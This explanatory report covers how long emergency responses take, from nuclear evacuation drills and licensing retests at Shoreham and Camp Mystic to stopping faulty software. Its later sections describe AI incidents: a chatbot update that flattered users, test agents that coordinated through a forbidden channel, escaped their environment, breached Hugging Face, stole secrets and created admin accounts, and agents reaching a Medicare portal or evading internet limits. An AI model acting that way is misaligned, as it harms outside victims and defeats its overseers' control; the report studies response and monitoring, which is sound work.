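Planners have more time to evacuate the area around a nuclear plant, but they must move many more people. The NRC requires American plants to estimate how long it would take to evacuate the surrounding area, usually within about 10 miles. Analysts count the residents, workers, visitors and people in places such as schools and hospitals, then estimate how many vehicles they would use and how soon each group would be ready to leave. A traffic model calculates when the vehicles would get out of the area. The analysts repeat the calculation for different times of day, seasons and weather, and usually report when 90% and 100% of the people would be out.

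A simplified example shows how road capacity and the number of vehicles affect evacuation time. Suppose 12,000 vehicles have to leave by roads that can carry a total of 4,000 vehicles an hour, and the queue begins 30 minutes after the warning. The last vehicle leaves after 12,000 ÷ 4,000 + 0.5, or 3.5 hours. If an accident halves the capacity of the roads, the evacuation takes 6.5 hours. With the roads at full capacity, it takes 4.1 hours if 2,400 more vehicles join the queue from outside the official area, which planners call a shadow evacuation.

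The estimate starts when officials tell the public to leave. Before that, the plant must recognise the emergency and notify the authorities, who then decide what to do. The NRC allows up to 15 minutes for the plant to classify the emergency and another 15 to notify the state and local authorities. Adding these 30 minutes to the example brings the total to four hours, not counting the time officials need to decide and alert the public.

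The NRC sets no maximum evacuation time. Officials use the estimated evacuation time to decide whether people could leave before radioactive material reached them or would be safer indoors, so an estimate that is too low could lead officials to send people onto crowded roads at the wrong time.

Plants and local authorities normally hold a large exercise every two years. NRC rules don't require the public to take part, so the exercise can check only some of the inputs:

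| Input | Can the exercise check it? | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time for officials to reach a decision | Yes, if they work in real time | Records of real emergencies |
| Time to send staff to direct traffic | Yes, if staff actually travel there | Separate drills |
| Time for families to get ready | No | Surveys and past evacuations |
| Capacity of the roads | No | Traffic counts and models |
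| Size of the shadow evacuation | No | Surveys and past evacuations |

An exercise can go perfectly without confirming the estimated evacuation time. Surveys are also uncertain, because people may not know how long they would spend collecting children or looking for a pet. The best check would be a real evacuation of a similar area, such as one caused by a wildfire or a chemical accident, although people may behave differently when the danger is radiation.

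### How drills mislead

Participants usually know when a drill will take place, so managers can make sure that experienced staff are on duty, radios are charged and buses have drivers. If the buses then leave within 20 minutes, they may be able to do so only when drivers are already waiting. Organisers could learn more by announcing only a range of several weeks for the drill, with safeguards to prevent real panic.

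Many drills take place in daylight on working days, when offices are full and people are awake. At night, the same plan may depend on one duty officer and on residents hearing a siren in their sleep. A daytime drill can still test radios or written instructions, but it is weak evidence of response times at night. Aircraft trials take place in the dark, which shows that organisers can sometimes reproduce a difficult condition safely.

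Volunteers in drills tend to be healthier and more willing than the people who would have to evacuate. Advance notice and favourable timing also make the results look better, and all these effects are hard to correct for afterwards. If a plan allows 60 minutes and volunteers take 50, one missing bus driver could use up the 10-minute margin. Planners should report the drill time together with who took part and which steps were simulated.

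A realistic drill is of little use if nobody acts on its findings. In July 2004, officials in Louisiana worked through how an imaginary hurricane called Pam would affect New Orleans. They identified serious difficulties in moving and sheltering people, but organisers postponed several follow-up workshops for lack of money. Some of the plans were still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005.

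Changing a written plan doesn't prove that a fault revealed by an exercise is gone. After a nuclear exercise, FEMA requires the most serious faults to be corrected within 120 days, which can include another drill. Other faults can wait until the next large exercise, up to two years later. This follow-up matters in cases like the Shoreham nuclear plant in New York, where a 1986 exercise revealed fundamental flaws in the emergency plan. Some plans are approved with even less evidence. State inspectors approved the emergency plan at Camp Mystic in Texas two days before the deadly flood of July 2025.

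If buses arrive 40 minutes late because the drivers had the wrong telephone number, correcting the number may solve the problem or reveal another delay. To find out, the organisers need to call the drivers again and time the buses, preferably with a different team on duty.

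## When should a licence wait for a retest?

After a failed or missing test, a regulator can withhold approval until someone runs the test, allow limited operation in the meantime, or allow normal operation with extra precautions. American nuclear law uses all three, depending on the circumstances. A new plant needs a full emergency exercise before it may run at full power, but can run at low power without one. An operating plant has a fixed time to make up a missed test or repair equipment that failed one.

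### The exercise before full power

Before 1979, American states and counties could choose whether to write emergency plans for the areas around nuclear plants. After that year's accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a presidential commission described "almost total confusion" in the response outside the plant. In 1980 the NRC made licences depend on reasonable assurance that people could and would take adequate protective measures in an emergency. A new plant also had to hold an exercise covering as much of the emergency plans as it reasonably could without requiring the public to take part.

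The full-participation emergency exercise originally had to take place within a year before the full-power licence was issued. The NRC's *Production and Utilization Facilities; Timing Requirements for Full Participation Emergency Preparedness Exercises* (1987) extended this limit to the current two years. Full power here means anything above 5% of the reactor's rated power.

A plant can run at up to 5% of full power without an official finding about emergency preparedness outside its fence. CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations, still showed this exemption in late August 2026. The physical argument for it is that the heat left after a shutdown is roughly proportional to the power at which the reactor has been running, so a new reactor that has only run at 5% has about a twentieth as much heat to remove as one that has run at full power. It also contains less radioactive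 material. Operators would therefore have more time to act, and a release would do less harm.

When the NRC revised its low-power rules in 1988, some members of the public objected. According to the NRC's summary of their comments, they said that low-power tests involve deliberately disabling safety systems, and that the Chernobyl reactor had been at low power when it exploded. That reactor was at about 6% of full power when the turbine test began, but its fuel had been in use for a long time at much higher power, so it held far more radioactive material than a new core would. Its design was also least stable at low power. The accident shows that low power alone doesn't make a reactor safe, though it isn't evidence that a new American reactor at 5% is dangerous.

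### Who may challenge the results

The Atomic Energy Act lets people affected by a licence request a hearing. In 1982 the NRC excluded emergency exercises from these hearings. Plants would still have to complete an exercise before running at full power, but the agency would assess it after the hearing, as it did with final tests of pumps and other equipment. The NRC argued that an exercise was more meaningful close to the start of full operation, and that keeping the hearing open until then was impractical.

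The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that campaigns on nuclear safety, sued. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1984), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the change by two votes to one. The NRC admitted that it relied on the exercise when deciding whether to issue a licence, so the court held that people who requested a hearing must be able to dispute the exercise's results there.

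The ruling allowed the agency to hold a short supplementary hearing on the exercise alone, close to the start of full operation. The agency could also dismiss complaints about minor problems during the exercise and consider only evidence that the plan itself was fundamentally flawed.

The court also distinguished emergency exercises from equipment tests. Equipment tests had objective acceptance criteria, and the NRC's staff had the technical skill to judge the results. Exercises had no such criteria, and officials had to weigh possibly conflicting reports from the company, the police, local governments and FEMA. By this reasoning, a regulator that sets more time limits before an exercise would face fewer disputes over the results.

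Judge George MacKinnon dissented. In his view, the NRC only had to predict whether the emergency plans would work, and the exercise belonged with the plant's final testing. He also warned that hearings cause costly delays, especially when a plant is almost ready to operate. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in 1985.

### The Shoreham exercise

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) built the Shoreham nuclear plant in Suffolk County, New York. GAO's *Unique Features of Shoreham Nuclear Plant Emergency Planning* reports that the county and the state refused to prepare an emergency plan because they believed local conditions made an effective one impossible. LILCO became the first licence applicant to take on emergency planning outside its plant, using its employees and contractors.

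Suffolk County had made it a crime to take part, without its approval, in an exercise that simulated the roles of county officials. A federal court overturned the law three days before the exercise, as reported in *Long Island Lighting Co. v. County of Suffolk* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1986). Federal employees were to play some of the absent officials, according to a document in the Reagan Library.

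LILCO held the exercise on 13 February 1986 and told its staff the date in advance. At 10:24 a simulated broadcast advised people to evacuate. The plan relied on traffic guides at 128 posts to keep cars moving, and it assumed that congestion would begin an hour after the broadcast. All the parties to the later hearing accepted that most guides should have been in place by then. NRC's *Initial Decision (Emergency Plan Exercise)* (1988), written by a board of three administrative judges, gives the actual times:

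| Area from which guides set out | Time after the broadcast |
|---|---|
| Patchogue | 64% in place after about 1 hour, 93% after about 1 hour 5 minutes |
| Port Jefferson | 38% in place after 1 hour 35 minutes, 83% after 2 hours 35 minutes |
| Riverhead | Posts observed by FEMA staffed after about 1 hour 25 minutes to 1 hour 45 minutes |

At Riverhead, the guides spent about half an hour waiting for equipment and instructions. The equipment trailer had only one door, and LILCO later added a second. The company argued that the delays at Port Jefferson would have lengthened the evacuation by less than 19 minutes. The board refused to consider this, because LILCO's plan depended on directing traffic and another board was considering whether traffic direction was necessary. It was reasonable to hold the company to its own plan, although that estimate, if correct, would help in judging how urgent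 a retest was.

FEMA also tested how LILCO would respond to surprises. At 10:40 an evaluator handed a coordinator a message that a gravel truck and three cars were blocking a road. The coordinator tried to verify the report and did not tell his superiors. The person in charge of the evacuation learned of the accident 93 minutes later, when a FEMA official told him. His staff then ordered a diversion within seven minutes. Most of the delay came from passing on the message within one building, so a separate drill for the tow-truck crew would not have revealed it.

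A second simulated accident involved an overturned fuel truck that was leaking. The road crew arrived 3 hours and 6 minutes after FEMA introduced the problem. LILCO argued that in a real accident many people would have reported the truck. They probably would have, but the same staff would then have had more messages to pass on.

One slow response did not affect the decision. LILCO planned to send drivers with loudspeakers into areas where a siren had failed. In the three areas that FEMA observed, the drivers took 70, 78 and 90 minutes, and the slowest had covered only about half the area after 90 minutes. Suffolk County said the limit was 45 minutes. The board found that no rule set a time limit for this backup, so the drivers could not fail for being slow.

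### What counts as a fundamental flaw?

The NRC told the board to consider only fundamental flaws, meaning problems that prevented a finding of reasonable assurance that protective measures could and would work. LILCO wanted a problem to count only if it substantially affected public safety, was pervasive, and was too serious to correct with training, new equipment or simple changes to the plan.

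The board broadly accepted the first two parts of LILCO's test but rejected the last. How easy a problem is to correct affects only the work needed to remove it, and the public is still at risk until someone does that work. Under that test, a trailer with one door could never have held up a licence, even if the queue outside it delayed a whole evacuation.

The board found fundamental flaws in communications, training and the staffing of traffic posts. It barred a full-power licence until LILCO had corrected them and demonstrated the corrections in a new exercise graded by FEMA. LILCO had held several drills since February 1986, but only its own contractors had observed them, and those contractors still found communication problems that October.

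The standard was open to argument. John Frye, who chaired the board, agreed that communications had failed but saw no evidence that the structure set out in the plan was at fault. In another case, an NRC appeal board excluded a complaint under the same standard. By the NRC's account, a court later rejected the appeal board's explanation as too "terse".

The Shoreham case supports both sides of the 1984 dispute. The hearing involved 34 witnesses, and the board issued its decision almost two years after the exercise, 12 days before the exercise would have been out of date under the two-year limit. MacKinnon was right that hearings could cause long delays. But the hearing also revealed a problem that FEMA's evaluators had not. FEMA had found the traffic guides late only at Riverhead, while the board found them late at Port Jefferson as well.

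LILCO held a second exercise in June 1988. The licensing proceedings continued with NRC's *Concluding Initial Decision on Emergency Planning* (1988), and the NRC granted a full-power licence in April 1989. By then LILCO had agreed with New York State to close the plant, which had cost about $6 billion and never operated commercially. Political opposition closed Shoreham, and the failed exercise had only delayed its licence. The low-power tests had made parts of the reactor radioactive, which made it harder to dismantle.

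### Missed and failed tests at a running plant

Staff at a running plant test emergency equipment repeatedly, so the NRC has separate rules for tests that staff miss and tests that the equipment fails. Its model operating rules let staff extend the normal interval between tests by up to a quarter to fit their schedule, so a test due every 31 days can wait nearly 39.

If staff find they have missed even this extended date, they don't have to treat the equipment as out of service immediately. They have 24 hours or the length of the normal interval, whichever is longer, to run the test. For a diesel generator's timed start, normally due every 184 days, that could be another 184 days. If the delay is longer than 24 hours, the plant must assess and manage the risk.

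This is generous, but equipment that passed its previous tests will usually pass the next one, and an unnecessary shutdown also carries some risk. Current versions of the rule allow the delay only if staff reasonably expect the equipment to pass. They require stronger evidence if nobody has ever run the test, because there are no earlier results to support that expectation.

When equipment fails a test, staff must declare it out of service at once. The model rules typically allow 72 hours to repair one diesel generator. Staff must check the plant's outside power lines within an hour and every eight hours after that. If both diesels are out of service, staff typically have two hours to restore one.

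When the repair time runs out, operators have to shut the reactor down. At a typical pressurised-water reactor, they have six hours to stop the nuclear reaction and 36 hours from the same moment to reach cold shutdown. Limits vary by plant, and some plants with an additional power source have longer to repair a diesel.

Making up a missed timed start can wait about 60 times as long as repairing a failed diesel. The difference makes sense because a missed test leaves doubt about whether the engine works, while a failed test shows that it doesn't meet its requirement.

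These limits may change. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, with final rules due by November 2026. Anyone who needs a particular limit should look it up in the plant's current licence.

### Camp Mystic

Regulators can also approve an emergency plan without evidence of how long it takes to carry out. On 2 July 2025, a Texas state inspector visited Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp on the Guadalupe River. The inspector answered "Yes" to a question on the inspection form about whether the camp had a written disaster plan and had posted it, according to KTNV's *Camp Mystic passed a state inspection of its emergency procedures*. The state's inspection reports from the previous five years gave no details of the camp's plans, according to CBS News' *Camp Mystic disaster plan approved 2 days before Central Texas flood*.

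Early on 4 July, the river rose from 14 feet to 29.5 feet within an hour (Associated Press, 2025), or about a foot every four minutes. The flood killed 25 campers and two counsellors, and the camp's director died while trying to rescue campers.

In their final report, issued in June 2026, investigators hired by the Texas legislature found that the camp had no written emergency plans that met the state's requirements and that staff had no assigned evacuation duties (Nogueras Ramos, 2026, *Texas lawmakers issue final Camp Mystic investigative report*). The instructions in the cabins told people to stay where they were. These findings conflict with the inspector's "Yes", unless the inspector checked only that some document existed.

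The investigators also found that counsellors could not reach the camp's owners during the flood. Lawmakers said they didn't remember knowing this when they passed new safety laws in 2025. A single night drill in which a counsellor had to wake the owners would probably have revealed the problem.

In 2026 Camp Mystic applied for a licence to reopen its Cypress Lake campus, where nobody had died in the flood. On 23 April the state health department sent the camp a notice listing 22 parts of its emergency plan as insufficient, missing or incomplete (Reuters, *Texas Blocks Camp Mystic Reopening Over Flood Plan Flaws*, 2026). The state would not license the camp until it corrected them, and gave it 45 days to submit a new plan.

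Reuters reports that most of the state's 174 youth camps received similar notices, while CBS News' *Texas regulators flag safety deficiencies at Camp Mystic ahead of potential reopening* (2026) reports that all 174 camps that had submitted plans received them.

Camp Mystic did not reopen that summer, apparently before the state had ruled on a corrected plan. It filed for bankruptcy in June (CBS News, *Camp Mystic files for bankruptcy nearly a year after deadly Texas floods*, 2026). The Texas Rangers, a state police agency, are also conducting a criminal investigation. In an affidavit, they said they believed camp leaders had committed crimes including manslaughter (DeGuzman, *Texas Rangers pursuing Camp Mystic criminal investigation*, 2026).

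The 2026 review was much stricter than the inspection a year earlier, but the faults it reportedly found were still mostly in the documents. They included inadequate maps of evacuation routes, unclear staff duties and no named person to monitor the weather radio. A camp could correct all of these without measuring how long it takes to wake several cabins of children at night and walk them uphill. A retest should measure that time, and the camp could do this with adult volunteers before any campers arrive.

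### Waiting, limited operation or extra precautions

Waiting is best when people can run the test before operation begins and a failure could kill many people. Most of the problems at Shoreham were of this kind. For example, people can measure how long it takes to hand out traffic cones before the reactor is running.

The best argument against waiting is that some response times can be measured only on a running system. Engineers need steam to bring a turbine up to speed before they can measure how long it will power a pump. They also can't measure how quickly a new plant's operators notice a fault during months of routine work until the operators have done some. If regulators insisted on this evidence first, the plant could never start, or its owner would have to present a poor substitute as proof.

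This argument justifies operating the system for a test, but not putting it into unrestricted service. The Chernobyl staff needed steam for their turbine test, but the reactor didn't have to have been in service for more than two years. The argument also applies to only part of the response time, because engineers at a new plant can time the diesel generators and valves, and crews can practise in a simulator, before anyone starts the reactor.

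Staged approval, in which the regulator permits limited operation first, suits these remaining measurements. It should reduce the possible harm and make the missing test possible. The 5% licence reduces the harm, but running a reactor at 5% of full power doesn't show how fast traffic guides can reach their posts. For the evacuation plan, its only benefit is that other tests can go ahead in the meantime. Under federal regulations (eCFR), a plant can also apply to test at up to 1% of full power while its licensing hearing is pending.

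Limited operation can also cause irreversible harm. At Shoreham, it left a radioactive reactor that never supplied customers commercially. Some emergency responses also matter at low power, particularly those of the plant's own staff. According to a court opinion published by Justia, opponents of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire challenged a low-power licence because the NRC had held no hearing on flaws that a June 1988 exercise had allegedly revealed in the onsite emergency plan. Each stage therefore needs evidence for the responses it depends on.

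Extra precautions, or compensating measures, work best when they reduce the need for a fast response. Boeing did this by limiting how far its software could move the 737 MAX's stabiliser. Camp Mystic's plan to use only the campus where nobody had died was another attempt, though the state still wanted a sound emergency plan for that campus. A precaution is much weaker if it relies on another untested response. After the Shoreham exercise, LILCO added a traffic engineer to its command centre, but the board found that this and the company's other changes had not fixed the communication problems.

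A compensating measure also needs a deadline. The 72 hours allowed for a diesel repair are tolerable partly because they end in a shutdown.

### Putting a price on the wait

A simple calculation can help a regulator decide whether a plant should operate before a test. The expected cost of untested operation is:

cost = p × d × w × C

Here p is the chance that the response-time claim is false, d is the number of times a year the protection has to act, w is the number of years until the test, and C is the loss each time the protection fails.

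Suppose there is a 20% chance that the claim is false, the protection has to act once in 100 years on average, the test is three months away, and a failure would cost $10 billion. The expected cost of operating until the test is 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.25 × $10 billion, or $5 million. If delaying the plant until the test would cost about $1 million a day, or $90 million in total, operating is cheaper. If the protection has to act once a year on average, the expected cost of operating rises to $500 million and waiting is cheaper.

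These figures are only illustrative, but they show which inputs matter:

| Situation, with a loss of $10 billion per failure | p | d | w | Expected cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Protection needed once in 100 years | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.25 | $5 million |
| Protection needed every year | 0.2 | 1 | 0.25 | $500 million |
| Once in 100 years, but the test is five years away | 0.2 | 0.01 | 5 | $100 million |
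| Once in 100 years, and the claim is known to be false | 1 | 0.01 | 0.25 | $25 million |

With the original values of p, w and C, the two choices cost the same when d is 0.18, or about one demand every five and a half years. A regulator who is unsure whether the protection will have to act once every three years or once every ten can't settle the question with this calculation alone.

The regulator can use the same formula to compare the alternatives to waiting. In the case with one demand a year, limiting operation so that the possible loss fell to $500 million would lower the expected cost to $25 million. An independent backup that worked nine times out of ten would lower it to $50 million. If the backup worked only half the time, the expected cost would be $250 million, so the regulator would need good evidence that it works nine times out of ten.

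The rule assumes that a false claim always leads to the full loss, although a pump that starts a second late may do no harm. It also assumes that the test would reveal a false claim and that someone could then correct the problem. If the test would reveal only half of all false claims, waiting would prevent only half of the expected loss. The rule also leaves out the wider harm that delay can cause, for example if a more polluting power station has to run in the meantime.

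The formula also leaves out who bears the losses. The company pays for most of a delay, while the people living nearby would suffer much of the harm from an accident, and money can't fully compensate for deaths. A company that made this calculation for itself might count only the part of C it expected to pay.

More seriously, the last row of the table shows that the formula favours three months of operation even when everyone knows the protection will fail, because $25 million is less than $90 million. Few people living near the plant would accept that. A failed test is also a reason to doubt the rest of the safety analysis, but p covers only one claim. Regulators should therefore treat a failed test separately, as the NRC does, and allow only a short time for repairs.

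The value of w also depends on whether the regulator lets the plant start before the test. Once a plant is operating, its owner has less reason to hurry, and a test planned for three months later can slip by years. In the first case in the table, operating would become more expensive than the $90 million delay after four and a half years. The regulator can prevent this by issuing a licence that expires on a fixed date unless the plant has passed.

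## How long has it taken to stop or roll back software and AI systems?

A computer can end a program in a fraction of a second, but in real incidents people have taken from 45 minutes to more than a week to stop software that was causing harm. Much of that time usually passed before anyone gave the command to stop it.

Shutting down an AI system means ending its computation and its ability to act through accounts, tools and queued tasks. A model that no longer answers customers may still be running inside the company, and a task it has already started may continue without it. Rollback means returning a service to an earlier version known to work. A useful record of either gives the times of five events: the start of the harm, its detection, the decision to act, the stop and the completed repair. Public reports usually omit some of these times.

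### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software installation cost it more than $460 million. The most detailed account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market.

Knight had been installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched this function on. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades, without retesting the old function. So when orders with the signal reached the missed server, the old function kept buying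 and selling long after it had filled them.

From 8:01 a.m. an internal system at Knight sent 97 e-mails that named the old function, but the company had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The market opened at 9:30, so Knight had 89 minutes to prevent the whole loss.

Senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as trading began, but couldn't tell where they came from. The technology team spent about 45 minutes looking for the cause while the system stayed connected to the market. In that time, the system turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

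One attempted repair made things worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, but incoming orders still carried the signal, which now activated the old function on those servers too.

Knight's staff could have disconnected the system without diagnosing the fault. Doing so would have interrupted the firm's business with its customers, which is a reason to hesitate, and Knight had given them no procedure for such an incident. The SEC concluded that the staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

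An automatic limit could have stopped the orders without waiting for a human decision. The unexplained trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop new orders. The firm ended up with unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion. At the average pace over the 45 minutes, these positions would have passed $2 million in about one second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of its other trading.

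When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Its loss came from these positions. The faulty orders had also moved market prices, so some other investors traded at worse prices.

### CrowdStrike, 2024

CrowdStrike released a faulty update to the security software on its customers' Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The company withdrew the update 78 minutes later, at 05:27, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports. By then more than eight million devices had crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

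The total of 78 minutes is not enough to show how many machines a faster response would have saved, because that depends on when the machines crashed. If the crashes had been spread evenly, at more than 100,000 a minute, withdrawing the update twice as fast would have saved about four million machines. But they were probably not spread evenly, and if most machines downloaded the update in the first few minutes, a withdrawal after 39 minutes would have saved far fewer.

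Withdrawing the update protected machines that had not yet received it. It did much less for those that had already crashed, because a computer has to stay online long enough to download the corrected file. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gave customers a separate workaround for machines that kept crashing, which thousands of organisations had to repair individually.

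CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) records how many of the company's Windows sensors (its program on each computer) were back online. By 5 p.m. Pacific time on 24 July, the number was more than 97% of what it had been before the update. Reaching that level took nearly six days from the release, more than 100 times as long as the withdrawal. On 29 July the figure was about 99%, which is within the normal weekly variation of about 1%.

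The 97% figure overstates how complete the repair was because it covers all the sensors, including those on machines that never crashed. If a tenth of the machines had crashed and 3% of all machines were still offline, 30% of the crashed machines would still have needed repair. Recovery reports should state how many of the affected machines are working again.

### The GPT-4o rollback, 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, because the update had made the chatbot too agreeable. The new version flattered users and could also reinforce their doubts, anger or impulsive plans.

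According to OpenAI's account, published on 2 May 2025, the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It monitored how people used the new version for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. They began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

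Detection and decision therefore took about three days, and the rollback took one. Flattery is harder to detect than a server crash because one flattering answer looks much like a friendly one, and the pattern appears only across many conversations. Some of the expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its measurements and the trial with users looked good.

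The change to the system prompt was a useful intermediate step because it may have removed much of the harm a day before the rollback could, and it was less risky than the hasty removal of code at Knight. But the change was new, and staff had written it within hours, so it also needed checking. Neither the prompt change nor the rollback could help people who had already acted on the chatbot's advice, and nobody has measured how many did.

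### The takedown of Anthropic's models, June 2026

Anthropic, another AI developer, released its model Fable 5 to customers worldwide on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the U.S. government ordered the company to suspend all access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

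When access ended is less certain. Anthropic's statement says that it "must abruptly disable" the models for all its customers. A summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, says that, on the same day, the company announced it had done so. If access ended by midnight, the takedown took at most 6 hours and 39 minutes.

The takedown reportedly took less than 90 minutes, which would mean that access ended before 6:51 p.m. However, that figure may be the deadline the government set rather than the time the company took. The time also depends on what counts as the end of access. Refusing new requests is quicker than waiting for the last running task to finish, and Anthropic also sells models through other companies' cloud services, where access would have to end too.

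The order applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic switched the models off for everyone to be sure of complying. A company can probably do that much faster than it can check every user's nationality. Blocking customers alone would not have been enough, because the order also covered employees, who may use a model through internal systems.

Even an exact time would be weak evidence of how fast a developer could respond to a dangerous model. The government had already made the decision, so Anthropic did not have to notice a hazard or agree on what to do about it, much like participants in a drill that starts with a signal. Both models later returned to service.

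### The attack on Hugging Face, July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could attack computers, in an environment meant to keep them off the public internet.

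METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a channel they were not meant to have. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The following timeline comes mainly from a technical report by OpenAI:

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
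| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test does not have to stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain confidential data from Hugging Face |
| 13 July, 00:54 | Agents copy more Hugging Face data, in the last such event listed |
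| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A new alert concerns unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin to stop the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Staff report that all work using the main model's family has been shut down |
| 29 July | Staff find and shut down another version from the same family |

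If the hazard started when the agents reached the internet, OpenAI had about 3.2 days before the first data theft. It began to stop the test after 11.7 days, so the margin was −8.5 days (3.2 − 11.7), even without counting the time needed to finish the stop.

The response took 22 days, counted from the first alert on 27 June. A company could make the same response look much faster by counting from the alert on 19 July, since staff began to stop the test 5 hours and 34 minutes later. That figure is correct, but the 19 July alert concerned different activity and came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

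The first alert is the most important event in the timeline. Two weeks before the breach, the monitoring tool detected the activity and responders traced it to the right test, but they let the test continue. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' communication in early July. An internal team had already seen such communication, and some forbidden internet access, around 26 May, but this did not lead to a stop.

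The repair on 5 and 6 July did not last either. Staff rebuilt the internal service within about five and a half hours of opening the incident and removed the weaknesses they knew about. Agents reached the internet less than two days after the rebuilt service went online. A quick repair can shorten an outage while leaving the hazard in place. The tests resumed before anyone had shown that the agents could no longer get out.

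### What happened during the five and a half hours

On 19 July the agents were active inside OpenAI's own network. Between the alert and the first attempt to stop the test, they read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from an internal store. At 16:48 one of them created an administrator account, which staff deleted about eight hours later. At 17:34, three minutes before the stop began, an agent completed its test challenge.

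In the early hours of 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. These accounts are a good reason to define shutdown broadly, because an agent's accounts remain after its computation ends, and another agent may be able to use them.

Something similar had already happened on 19 July, when agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. The effects of the earlier runs could therefore continue even when those runs were inactive.

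Shutting down the models themselves took longer. OpenAI says staff reported that all work with the main model's family had been shut down by 23 July. That report seems to have been incomplete, because the company stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July and found another version on 29 July. By the strict definition, the shutdown took ten days from the alert on 19 July, mostly because staff had to find out where the models were running. The company is now developing tools to find and halt tests across its systems.

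### Who ended the attack?

The attack on Hugging Face was over before OpenAI knew about it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. But METR found that many of the agents' runs had stopped early on 12 July, for reasons it could not explain. Hugging Face's response and these stoppages may both have helped end the attack. If many of the runs reached the end of their allotted time, the attack might have lasted longer under a different test schedule, so its length is poor evidence of how fast anyone can stop such an attack.

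The two-day figure is also hard to fit into the timeline, because only about 44 hours passed between the first theft of data and the last one listed. If Hugging Face needed two days from detection, either it noticed the attack almost at once or the two days include some of the clean-up. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives no clock times for the detection or the clean-up.

According to the disclosure, the attack took place over a weekend, which may have contributed to the delay. The company says it has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. Responses may be much slower on weekends than on working days, so emergency drills held only on working days may underestimate how long a response can take.

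Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. These measures prevent the agents from returning the same way, but can't retrieve what the agents had already copied, including four private collections of source code.

The independent investigation by METR and its partner, Redwood Research, did not check how fast OpenAI had responded. It covered the agents' behaviour up to 13 July, and its remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. The response times from 19 July onwards therefore come from OpenAI's account, although that account includes several details that reflect badly on the company.

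OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company designed the system knowing what had gone wrong. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and in June they had not acted on one. The company now expects teams to pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, which addresses that weakness more directly than earlier alerts do.

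### Medicare and the September training run

Two other incidents in 2026 have less detailed timelines. On 18 June an AI agent reportedly gained access to an online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent's developer learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

Detection and notification together took 84 days. Only the month of the discovery is clear, so detection took between 44 and 74 days and notification took the remaining 10 to 40. If the agent's task had ended in June, there was nothing left to shut down by the time anyone noticed. The remaining protective actions, such as checking which records the agent had seen or changing the portal's security, were up to the government, which could not respond until somebody told it what the developer knew.

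Notification is part of the time required whenever the victim has to act, but it is easy to leave out of a response-time claim because it happens between two organisations. The delay in notifying Hugging Face did less damage than it might have, because the company had found the attack itself and had already replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI reported to it on 20 July.

In the second incident, on 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the news agency Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had also announced a pause in other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents during the summer in which agents had probed American government websites.

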